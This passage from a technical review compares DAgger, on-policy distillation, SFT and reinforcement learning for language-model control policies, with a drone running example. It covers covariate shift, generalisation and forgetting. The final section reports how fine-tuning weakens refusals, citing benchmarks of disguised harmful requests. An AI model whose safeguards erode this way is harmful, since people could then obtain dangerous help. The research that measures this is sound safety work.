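In step 2, the expert can also make some decisions, which stops a weak early policy from reaching states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert is in control only in the first round, often works best. They proved that, with enough rounds, DAgger achieves the linear bound above. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so it does not strictly apply to language models. In practice, DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game with a human expert and in Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

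A rule-based expert suits DAgger well because it can label any state immediately and with almost no compute, whereas a person would have to label thousands of situations without being in control. For the drones, collecting another 38,000 states would take about two hours of flying at 0.2 seconds per decision, with most of that time spent running the language model. SFT on the doubled data would take about 12 hours, bringing the total to about 14 hours, the same as GRPO. Neither the drone project nor the car project tried DAgger.

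DAgger still copies the expert, including its faults. The rules may also give poor advice in states that they rarely produce, and more labels don't help when the expert uses information that the learner lacks. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that missing information can matter more than compounding errors. Many robot policies carry out several actions before observing the scene again, and researchers often say this helps because fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding errors, including a variant of DAgger, changed this benefit much less than switching to an expert that used only the current scene and no memory.

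### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also trains a model in situations that it reaches itself, but it uses a teacher model's probabilities instead of the teacher's actions. The student acts, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to make each of the same choices. The choice of action $a$ in situation $s$ then gets the weight

$$w(s,a)=\ln\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s).$$

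Training makes choices with positive weights more likely and choices with negative weights less likely. On average, this reduces the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$ in the situations the student visits.

In the running example, the student gives Accelerate, Hold and Decelerate probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. If a teacher gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, the weights are −2.64, −1.72 and 3.81. Four samples of Accelerate would give GRPO no learning signal, but distillation would make Accelerate less likely.

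The method fails when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as they are for many commercial models. A rule-based expert has no useful probabilities either. If its chosen action is assigned a probability of 1 and the others 0, every wrong action gets a weight of minus infinity. DAgger needs only the expert's action, so it is the natural choice for the drones.

Distillation also works poorly from a *cold start*, when the student is still weak. The student's early runs go wrong quickly, and the teacher's feedback then goes to situations that a competent policy would never reach. The untrained drone model rarely finished a flight without a near mid-air collision, so early training on its own flights would include many such situations.

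### Experiments with software agents

Li and colleagues compared these methods on agents that repair software. An agent searches files, edits code and runs commands over up to 100 turns, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The training problems came from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with automatic tests.

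In the DAgger-style method, either the teacher or the student, chosen at random, acted on each turn. The teacher labelled every turn, whoever had acted, and the student trained on these labels. The teacher acted on every turn in the first of five rounds, on about 80% in the second and on about 60% in the last three. In a variant, the student acted alone for up to 40 turns, then the teacher finished the task.

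The table shows the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software issues. Li and colleagues used 466 of its 500 problems because the other 34 would not run on their system.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
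| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger-style method beat SFT by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger one, on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6, and GRPO by 15.7 and 21.6.

The lead over distillation is uncertain. With 466 problems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 3 points if the results are independent, so each lead is only 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors. The ranking is the same for both students, which adds some support for the lead.

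The lead over GRPO is far too large to be chance, but the comparison was uneven. GRPO trained on 293 problems of moderate difficulty, while the other methods could draw on 2,338. Its students also had no warm start, as in the drone project. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model submitted a solution to only 52% of the problems. GRPO raised this to 53% and SFT to 98%, so much of SFT's lead over GRPO may come from learning to submit a solution at all.

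SFT had less data than the DAgger-style method because the researchers kept only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests. But they also compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples. On 100 of the SWE-bench problems, the smaller student peaked at 20% with SFT and reached 26% with the DAgger-style method.

The most direct evidence of covariate shift is the KL divergence between the smaller student and the teacher in situations that the student had reached itself. During SFT, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10.

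Even so, the student never took more than about 40% of the turns during training. At that share, it had about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row, so the training data rarely included the results of a long series of its own mistakes. In a drone simulator, the student could make all the decisions after the first round, since a simulated crash does no harm.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examines how long a teacher should stay in control after taking over from a student. The researchers first trained the student by SFT on complete demonstrations. They then let it act, had the teacher take over at a random point, and added the teacher's steps to the training data. They compared this with collecting more complete demonstrations. The table shows the gain from the shortest takeovers that met their criteria for improvement, relative to the best model trained only on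 complete demonstrations.

| Task | Turn limit | Teacher's steps | Gain in points (95% interval) | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia | 5 | 2 | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| Command-line work | 32 | 3 | 5.4 (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| Household chores in a text game | 50 | until the end | 1.1 (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

Training in the student's own situations gave clear gains in two of the three tasks. The gain did not grow steadily with task length, contrary to what a simple reading of the quadratic bound might suggest, although the tasks also used different models.

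The brief takeovers also needed less computing than the alternatives. On household chores in unfamiliar homes, the student reached 77.2% after 0.67 hours of GPU time. On-policy distillation never exceeded 72.9% in 9.9 hours, even though it started from a student already trained with SFT, so a cold start does not fully explain its lower score. On the Wikipedia task, GRPO and Dr. GRPO needed about 4.5 and 5.6 times as much computing as one-step takeovers to reach the same accuracy.

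### Do open-loop scores predict safety?

Compounding errors are one reason why a good open-loop score doesn't guarantee safe driving. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier evidence in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*. One study found that the car's own state, such as its speed, largely accounts for the usual open-loop measures of path error, so a planner can score well by predicting that the car will carry on as before. Another found that planners with strong open-loop results still collided in scenarios where they had to interact with other road users.

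Hu and colleagues then tested VAD, a planner trained on recorded drives, in closed loop on the 220 Bench2Drive routes. It completed 56% of a route on average and had 117 collisions in total. They left VAD unchanged but added a program that generates alternatives to its planned path and rejects any that would bring the car too close to another road user's predicted position. The program can also limit the car's speed and apply the brakes.

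With this addition, the car completed 72% of a route on average and had 97 collisions. It also drove further, so collisions per unit of distance fell by about 35%, assuming the routes were of similar length. VAD's own open-loop score would have been the same in both cases.

In the drone study, the base, GRPO and SFT models ranked in the same order on open-loop accuracy and closed-loop success. This is weak evidence that accuracy predicts safety, because there were only three models and their accuracies were far apart. Accuracy also can't explain why the SFT model succeeded much more often in one scenario than in another.

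A simple way to measure how much covariate shift contributes is to have the rules label every state that the model's drones reach in a closed-loop test. If the model's agreement with the rules fell from 88% on the expert's states to 70% on its own, covariate shift would be a serious problem, and DAgger would be the obvious remedy. If agreement stayed at 88%, the near mid-air collisions would have to come from mistakes that the model also makes in ordinary traffic, or from the rules themselves.

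## Generalisation to situations outside the training data

Covariate shift comes from a policy's own actions, but a deployed policy also faces changes it did not cause. A drone operator might reword the prompt or rename Decelerate as "Slow". New routes might cross at unfamiliar angles. Denser traffic might make the right action harder to work out, and another company's drones might not give way as the training traffic did. A policy can cope with one of these changes and fail at another, so saying that it generalises means little without specifying the change.

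Sharifi and colleagues used new layouts in their closed-loop test and also introduced new neighbours, as drones flown by the language model flew alongside the rule-based drones found in the training data. They report no closed-loop flights on the training layouts, so their results don't show how much either change reduced performance. They did not test changes in wording. Dagda and colleagues tested their car on pedestrian crossings, rain and highways, but their training data came from the same kinds of scene, so their test measures performance on new examples of familiar conditions.

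Evidence about the other changes comes mostly from puzzles and mathematics, with some from software agents and robot arms.

### Where "SFT memorises, RL generalises" comes from

Many researchers hold that SFT memorises its training data while reinforcement learning (RL) learns rules that transfer. The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on two tasks. In a card game, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It turns by compass directions such as "northeast" in training and by commands such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

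The researchers also changed what the model saw between training and testing, from black suits to red ones and from routes in New York to routes in other cities.

The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same amount of compute for each. All figures are percentages.

| Change in the test | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
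|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction commands, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction commands, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New suit colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every result improved with RL and worsened with SFT, but by very different amounts. With new card values, RL gained only three or four percentage points, and the model still failed about 85% of the puzzles. The percentages for new cities are all multiples of 1/18, so the test probably used only 18 routes. If so, SFT's decline there would be a single route, but RL's lead of 14 routes to 2 would still be far too large to be due to chance.

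The oddest figure is SFT's 1.3% in text navigation. The researchers scored each step separately, so random guessing among a handful of commands should do better. The model was probably still answering with compass directions, which could never be right under the new rule.

One reason the experiment is limited evidence about control policies is that its model could revise each answer after a checker commented on it. A drone policy that replies with one word has no earlier answer to revise. In the text card game, RL with ten checks improved accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points with one check. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about arithmetic. It separates proposing an answer from deciding whether to keep it, and finds that RL's better generalisation came mainly from better decisions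 about when to revise.

Second, RL depended on the SFT stage. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies that the checker could not score. RL also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model that had undergone too much SFT.

### The fixed-prompt explanation

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of SFT's failure to the training prompts. Let a prompt consist of instructions $c$ and a situation $s$. If the instructions are always the same text $c_0$, SFT minimises

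$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid c_0,\,s)\big].$$

A model that uses the instructions and one that ignores them can have the same loss, because the training data contain no case in which their answers would differ. Training therefore does not penalise the model for ignoring the instructions, and the model may stop using them.

Lin and colleagues tested this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. Their set-up closely resembles the drone project. The prompt describes the current position in text, a search program supplies the correct move, and the model gives one move at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,981 pairs of positions and correct moves. All the training puzzles had one box on a six-by-six grid, and the actions were always Up, Down, Left and Right.

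In the test, the prompt renamed the actions, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. Success rates fell to zero, from 98% for Qwen and 92% for Llama. A reply counted as valid if it used the new names, whether or not the move was good. Most replies were valid early in training, but the share soon collapsed.

In a further test, the prompt instructed the model to answer with numbers, but the scoring program deliberately accepted only the original words, so a model that followed its instructions would score zero. Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%, almost as often as in training conditions. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they were ignoring the answer-format instruction, which had never changed during training.

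To fix this, the researchers drew four random words for each training example, stated in the prompt which direction each word meant, and used the matching word as the label. A model that ignored the instructions could no longer reach a low loss. They also tried training on examples with worked reasoning before each move. The table shows Qwen's success rates as percentages. The column for renamed actions gives the lowest and highest rates across three sets of names.

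| Training | As in training | Renamed actions | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both | Mismatched instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 | 93 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 84–92 | 53 | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 22–80 | 53 | 57 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 100 | 97–100 | 74 | 58 | 40 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 55–76 | 34 | 36 | 10 | 0 |

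Varied prompts solved the problem with renamed actions but didn't help with harder puzzles, and success on the hardest ones fell from 19% to 9%. Worked reasoning helped most on puzzles with two boxes. Combining the two matched or beat every other method in every column that measures real success, and was well ahead of RL.

This is strong evidence that fixed prompts caused the failure, but weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL. In Sokoban, the RL reward was 1 for matching the search program's move and 0.1 for a wrong move in the right format. This reward was based on matching labels, as in the drone project, so RL had no information that SFT lacked. Many positions also allow several good moves, and the reward counted all but one as wrong.

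The worked reasoning came from another model, which the researchers had trained with RL on the same task. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from it and kept the correct ones, so the best SFT recipe still needed RL. The researchers also reported results from the training checkpoint with the best average over all these tests. A developer who doesn't know what changes to expect could not choose a checkpoint that way.

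The RL model also wrote reasoning, so the closest comparison is with SFT that used reasoning and fixed prompts. Neither method was consistently better when the actions were renamed, and SFT did better on harder puzzles. Reasoning may explain much of RL's advantage over answer-only SFT, because a model that writes out what each action name means before answering is more likely to use the right name.

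Lin and colleagues also repeated the card game, and their results show that Chu and colleagues' original test measured both whether a model follows a new rule and whether it can calculate with unfamiliar numbers. When face cards counted as 5, varied prompts raised Qwen's success from 23% to 71%. When face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, they raised it only from 6% to 7%. The second test requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which never appear in the training puzzles. SFT on worked reasoning solved 86% of these puzzles and RL 80%.

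Penalising drift in the model's weights from their original values partly substituted for varied prompts. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the puzzles when the actions were renamed, but its success rate in training conditions fell to 77%.

### Matching the number of answers

Another objection to the slogan is that RL usually trains on far more answers than SFT. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse than RL, but RL had sampled eight answers per problem.

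SFT improved as its training data grew. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL. With 138,000 answers, as many as RL had sampled in total, it did about as well. About 98,000 of those answers were wrong, but including them helped, perhaps because many contained correct steps. SFT overtook RL when 90% of its training answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

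The best-performing data again came mostly from a model that had already gone through RL, so the result shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, at least in mathematics, but not that developers can do without RL. Some of the measured generalisation may also come from differences in answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with about ten options per question, the untrained model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. The model trained with SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1%, far below chance, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of its replies.

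Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more answers to the variety of solution methods. They used a second model to label the methods in each answer and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often on other subjects. They also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that RL learns all the correct answers to a question equally, while SFT can neglect those that are rare in its data.

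The quality of the answers matters as well as their number. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images, proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the generalisation gap with RL.

### Early peaks and late recoveries

Results also depend on when the researchers stop training. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game and the navigation task, added a matrix problem, and tested many checkpoints. In the card game, Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50 of 1,100. Its accuracy with the new card values peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined, even though its accuracy under the training rule kept rising.

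RL from a later checkpoint recovered much of the lost accuracy but never exceeded the earlier peak. RL helped only when it started from checkpoints 420 to 1,200 of an extended run, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training puzzles. Outside that range, the model mostly failed or mostly succeeded, so the rewards gave PPO little to learn from. Chu and colleagues had compared RL with SFT after the decline, when SFT looked worst.

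Comparing RL with SFT at its peak out-of-distribution performance is fair only if developers can identify that peak. Ordinary training and test losses don't reveal it, because both keep falling after it has passed. Developers need a validation set with changed rules to find it. Jin and colleagues describe RL as an automatic way to limit the damage from training past the peak when no such set exists.

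*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* seeks an explanation in the data, whereas *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) examines the models' internal features. SFT quickly added specialised features, while RL changed the model more gradually and kept most of its existing features. Disabling a small set of features made the RL model worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its performance on unseen tasks. This is some of the better evidence that the training methods themselves differ. It is also compatible with the fixed-prompt explanation, since narrow data would make SFT more likely to build narrow features.

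Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found nearly the opposite pattern over time. They trained base models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, but its other abilities had hardly improved or had declined, which on its own would suggest that SFT doesn't generalise. After eight passes, however, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

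Repeating solutions helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Ways of reasoning may transfer to other subjects. Training on solutions to a simple arithmetic game, with their false starts and checks included, raised the science score to 53.0%. A set of lower-quality mathematics solutions reduced the programming score to 20.4%. Weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits. The gains also came with weaker refusals of harmful requests (see the next section).

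Ren and colleagues didn't train an RL model for comparison, so their work shows that SFT can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as RL. Their results probably differ from those of Jin and colleagues because the models were trained to give different kinds of answer. Long reasoning is hard to learn, and early checkpoints produce rambling text that hides what the model can do. Short answers are easy to fit, so a model can soon start relying on features of its prompts that never change. Sokoban, where each answer is a one-word move, followed the early-peak pattern, and a drone policy's replies are equally short.

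### Software agents and robot arms

RL has trouble with unfamiliar interfaces too. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen models with GRPO in five simulated environments, including a web shop, a household and a grid world. When the environment stayed the same, training on only easy tasks greatly improved performance on hard ones. In the web shop, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

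Transfer between environments was much weaker. The same model gained about 41 points on average in the environment where it trained, but only about 3 in the others. Training in the grid world lowered its web shop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Trial and error in one setting therefore doesn't guarantee competence in another. The environments differ in background knowledge, in how situations are described and in the available actions, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

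The evidence closest to physical control favours RL. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to control a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and places it in a container. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and an instruction into motor commands. They trained one version on demonstrations with SFT. They warm-started the other on 140 demonstrations, then trained it in the simulator using PPO, with rewards for completing stages of the task.

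The researchers tested three groups of changes:

- **Appearance:** new tables, textures and image noise. The two methods did about equally well.
- **Meaning:** new objects, new containers and new phrasings of the instruction. RL did moderately better.
- **Execution:** new starting positions, and objects that moved while the arm was reaching for them. RL did much better.

The argument about covariate shift predicts large gains in execution. When an object moves, the arm has to correct a movement already under way. A policy trained in the simulator has practised many such corrections after its own mistakes, while successful demonstrations contain few. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward was necessary. A comparison with DAgger, which also supplies corrections but uses no reward, would help test this.

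The choice of algorithm also mattered, as GRPO and DPO learned much less than PPO in this task. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's comparison within a group becomes unreliable when each action changes the situation for the next. If they are right, a drone project that moved from single replies to whole flights might need PPO as well as a new reward.

### What carries over to a one-word control policy

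No study covers all the changes a deployed drone would encounter. In the table, "partly" marks tests in which the task became harder only as a side effect of another change.

| Study | New instructions or action names | New appearance or layout | Harder cases | New kind of task | Different agents nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | yes | yes | partly | no | no |
| Lin and colleagues | yes | no | yes | no | no |
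| Jin and colleagues | yes | no | partly | no | no |
| Hou and colleagues | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Ren and colleagues | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Xi and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Liu and colleagues | yes | yes | partly | no | no |
| Sharifi and colleagues | no | yes | no | no | yes |

Several mechanisms behind these results need long answers. Worked reasoning helped SFT with harder cases, but the drone policy's replies are limited to ten tokens. If a reply of that length takes 0.2 seconds, 200 tokens of reasoning would take about four seconds for each drone, which is too slow for a decision every three seconds. Learning when to revise an answer also doesn't apply when the answer is a single word.

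The finding about the number of sampled answers also applies differently to a drone policy. A mathematics problem has many correct solutions, and the model can learn something different from each, but when the only correct reply is Decelerate, every correct sample is the same. A drone policy therefore needs a wider variety of situations rather than more sampled answers for each one. This fits the theory of Swamy and colleagues, under which there is no reason to expect online training to have an advantage on such a task.

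The fixed-prompt failure applies most directly, because Lin and colleagues found it in a policy that maps a written situation to a one-word action. Sharifi and colleagues used the same prompt format in training and in flight to keep the model's behaviour stable. The general instructions were the same in all 38,000 examples, so the model could learn to ignore them without increasing its loss.

Limiting training to one pass through the data does little to protect a model's ability to follow new instructions. The drone model saw 38,000 examples in its single pass. Lin and colleagues made 15 passes over a smaller set, for a total of about 60,000 examples counting repeats, and their models stopped following new instructions early in training. The drone project trained only small adapters, which may have preserved more of the original model's behaviour, but nobody has tested this.

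A model that fails to adapt to renamed actions is less dangerous than one that ignores a new rule. If the model answers Decelerate when the prompt asks for the number 3, the control program can detect the invalid reply and fall back on a safe action. But if an operator adds a sentence telling drones to keep twice the usual distance from a medical helicopter, a model that ignores the sentence will still give a valid reply, and the program will carry it out.

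Sharifi and colleagues warn of a different failure, in which the model partly reverts to its behaviour before fine-tuning. In their experience, this can happen when the prompt format differs from the training format. A changed prompt could therefore lead a model to keep applying the old rules when the rules have changed, or to stop applying them when only the wording has changed.

GRPO with a label-matching reward is not an obvious way to preserve instruction-following, because a model that ignores a fixed set of instructions also earns the full reward. GRPO might preserve more instruction-following only because it changes the model less, but then the model would also have learned less about flying.

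A program writes the prompt, so an engineer could avoid the problem by never changing it. But that would give up one of the few good reasons to use a language model instead of the rules, that the model might understand a new request in plain language.

A program could vary the prompts by rewriting every logged example with different wording and action names, without new flights. Some examples should also contain instructions that change the right action, such as a larger safety distance, and the rules that produce the labels should be adjusted to match. Varied prompts reduced Qwen's success in ordinary Sokoban puzzles by seven points when it gave only answers, so developers would have to check for a similar loss in ordinary traffic.

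The tests need only recorded situations, and each should change one thing at a time. The model's answers should stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased, but they should change with a larger safety distance wherever the adjusted rules give a different answer. To test mismatched instructions, a program would rename the actions and count how often the model still uses the old names.

Testing how a policy handles unfamiliar neighbours requires closed-loop flights. The drone study's mixed traffic is only a partial test, because its rule-based drones behaved exactly like those in the training data. A harder test would keep the routes the same and add drones that brake late, hold their speed or never give way. Liu and colleagues varied the tables, objects and positions during training, and a drone simulator could similarly vary how other drones behave. The policy would then learn through plain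 SFT how the expert responds to such neighbours, but only if the expert's rules can handle them.

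## Keeping the safety behaviour a model already has

Training a model for one task can weaken what it learned before, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. A policy that gets better at handling traffic may therefore lose safety behaviour it started with.

Most released chat models are trained to decline harmful requests before anyone teaches them a specific task, such as steering a drone. Task training can add safe habits, such as slowing down before a junction, but a later round can weaken those habits too.

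General safeguards hardly matter for a policy that can output only Accelerate, Hold or Decelerate. If the control program discards all other text, nobody can get bomb-making instructions out of the model, and the model cannot refuse a request. Its safe control behaviour still matters a great deal, because drones may collide if a warm start teaches the model to brake in good time and a reward for speed then trains this away. Something similar happened to the driving models whose successive plans no longer agreed after reward training, though that loss mainly affected comfort.

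An agent that also talks and uses tools needs to both refuse harmful requests and operate safely. For example, a dispatch assistant should decline a request to have a drone follow someone home, and it should also keep its drones clear of other aircraft.

### Why rewards may change a model less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on language models and on models that control robots. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. They attribute this to the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, rather than to the algorithm itself. In their experiments, the amount of forgetting depended on this divergence. A task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends towards those closest to the original model, while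 SFT can move the model arbitrarily far away, depending on its training examples.

The running example, with 0.70 for Accelerate, 0.28 for Hold and 0.02 for Decelerate, shows how this works. If the model learns to imitate the label Decelerate perfectly, it ends up $\ln(1/0.02)=3.91$ nats from its start. Now suppose that a reward accepts either Hold or Decelerate, because both keep the drones far enough apart. For any set $S$ of accepted actions and a starting policy $Q$, the closest policy that always earns the reward is at a distance of

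$$\min_{P(S)=1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=-\ln Q(S).$$

Here $Q(S)$ is 0.30, so the distance is 1.20 nats. The closest policy sets the probability of Accelerate to zero and scales up the other two in proportion, to 0.93 for Hold and 0.07 for Decelerate.

Reinforcement learning ends up near this policy because it works on the model's own samples. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that each step reweights answers the model already gives, so the new policy stays close to the old one. In the example, the model samples Hold 14 times as often as Decelerate, so Hold receives most of the reward. Even if training continued until the model always chose Hold, the distance would be only 1.27 nats.

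The advantage disappears with a label-matching reward. Only Decelerate earns the reward, so a fully trained policy is 3.91 nats from its starting policy whichever method produced it. A partly trained GRPO policy may still be closer, but only because it has learned less. The drone study's GRPO model learned much less than its SFT model, so comparing what the two had forgotten would have been unfair.

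Staying close to the original model can also preserve unsafe behaviour. If a policy keeps choosing Hold where the expert brakes, that is good only if Hold is safe.

### How much each method forgets

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining numbers to reach a target. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For GRPO, the model being trained sampled five answers per prompt, and a program scored them as right or wrong. The researchers then tested each model on the two tasks it had not trained on, on competition mathematics, and on two safety benchmarks. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests disguised to get round a model's safeguards, and WildGuardTest checks whether the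 model refuses harmful prompts.

The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other five tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
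| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The drop is in a combined measure of safety, mathematics and other abilities, so it does not show how much refusals deteriorated. Some of it may also reflect a change in how the models reply. After SFT on the arithmetic task, Llama's win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. The published SFT answers for that task contain no worked reasoning, and a model that has learned to reply with a bare equation would lose every such comparison, even if it retained its other abilities.

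Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own current answers is what protects it from forgetting. GRPO without a KL penalty forgot about as little as GRPO with one, except in instruction-tuned Llama models. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than GRPO but in most cases forgot far less than SFT. SFT gained most of the same protection when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Training on answers written only once, by the original model, was not enough.

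This remedy has little to offer a three-action policy with a fixed reply, because its correct samples are identical to the expert's labels.

Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with bell curves. If a single curve represents everything the model does and training has to move it, imitation keeps slightly more of the old position than reinforcement learning does. If one curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task, reinforcement learning can move the second and leave the first alone, whereas imitation also takes probability from the first. The researchers think the two-curve picture is closer to a real language model. Even with two curves, the model began to forget under reinforcement learning when the new task was far from anything it already did.

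Their results only partly support KL divergence as the explanation. Across the models and tasks for which they report it, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. When the smallest Llama model was trained on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced more divergence than SFT on its own answers (48 nats against 39) but less forgetting (29 points against 35).

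### The learning-rate objection

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) reaches a different conclusion from the same experiments. Joshi and colleagues reran four of them, averaging over three runs each, and added a version of SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Smaller batches mean more updates per pass, so the model can still learn the task in small steps. The table shows changes in percentage points, with the trained task before the slash and the other five tests after it.

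| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Settings affected forgetting far more than the choice between SFT and GRPO did in the larger model, but GRPO still preserved more than SFT in the smaller one.

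The original learning rate is uncertain. The appendix to *Retaining by Doing* gives $5\times10^{-6}$ for the larger models, but the released training script uses $5\times10^{-5}$, and Joshi and colleagues reproduced the severe forgetting with that rate. At $5\times10^{-6}$, SFT on instructions caused a drop of only 1.6 points. The published drops for the larger Llama model therefore probably come from a learning rate ten times higher than the paper states.

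Joshi and colleagues mainly compare SFT with *self-distillation*, in which a copy of the model reads the expert's answer and then guides the student through answers that the student writes itself. This trains on the model's own samples but uses no reward, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT is as safe as reinforcement learning in general. The researchers chose the settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the average change on nine older abilities. They also publish the two safety scores separately (higher is better), which makes this the most useful evidence here on safeguards.

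| Qwen 7B trained on | Method | Average of nine abilities | Disguised harmful requests | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | none | 61.9 | 21.5 | 77.2 |
| Chemistry | SFT | 60.5 | 18.0 | 75.1 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 58.7 | 13.4 | 73.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 59.1 | 17.6 | 73.8 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 59.8 | 15.8 | 74.3 |
| Law exam | SFT | 51.9 | 10.7 | 65.2 |
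| Law exam | Self-distillation | 56.5 | 11.8 | 70.9 |

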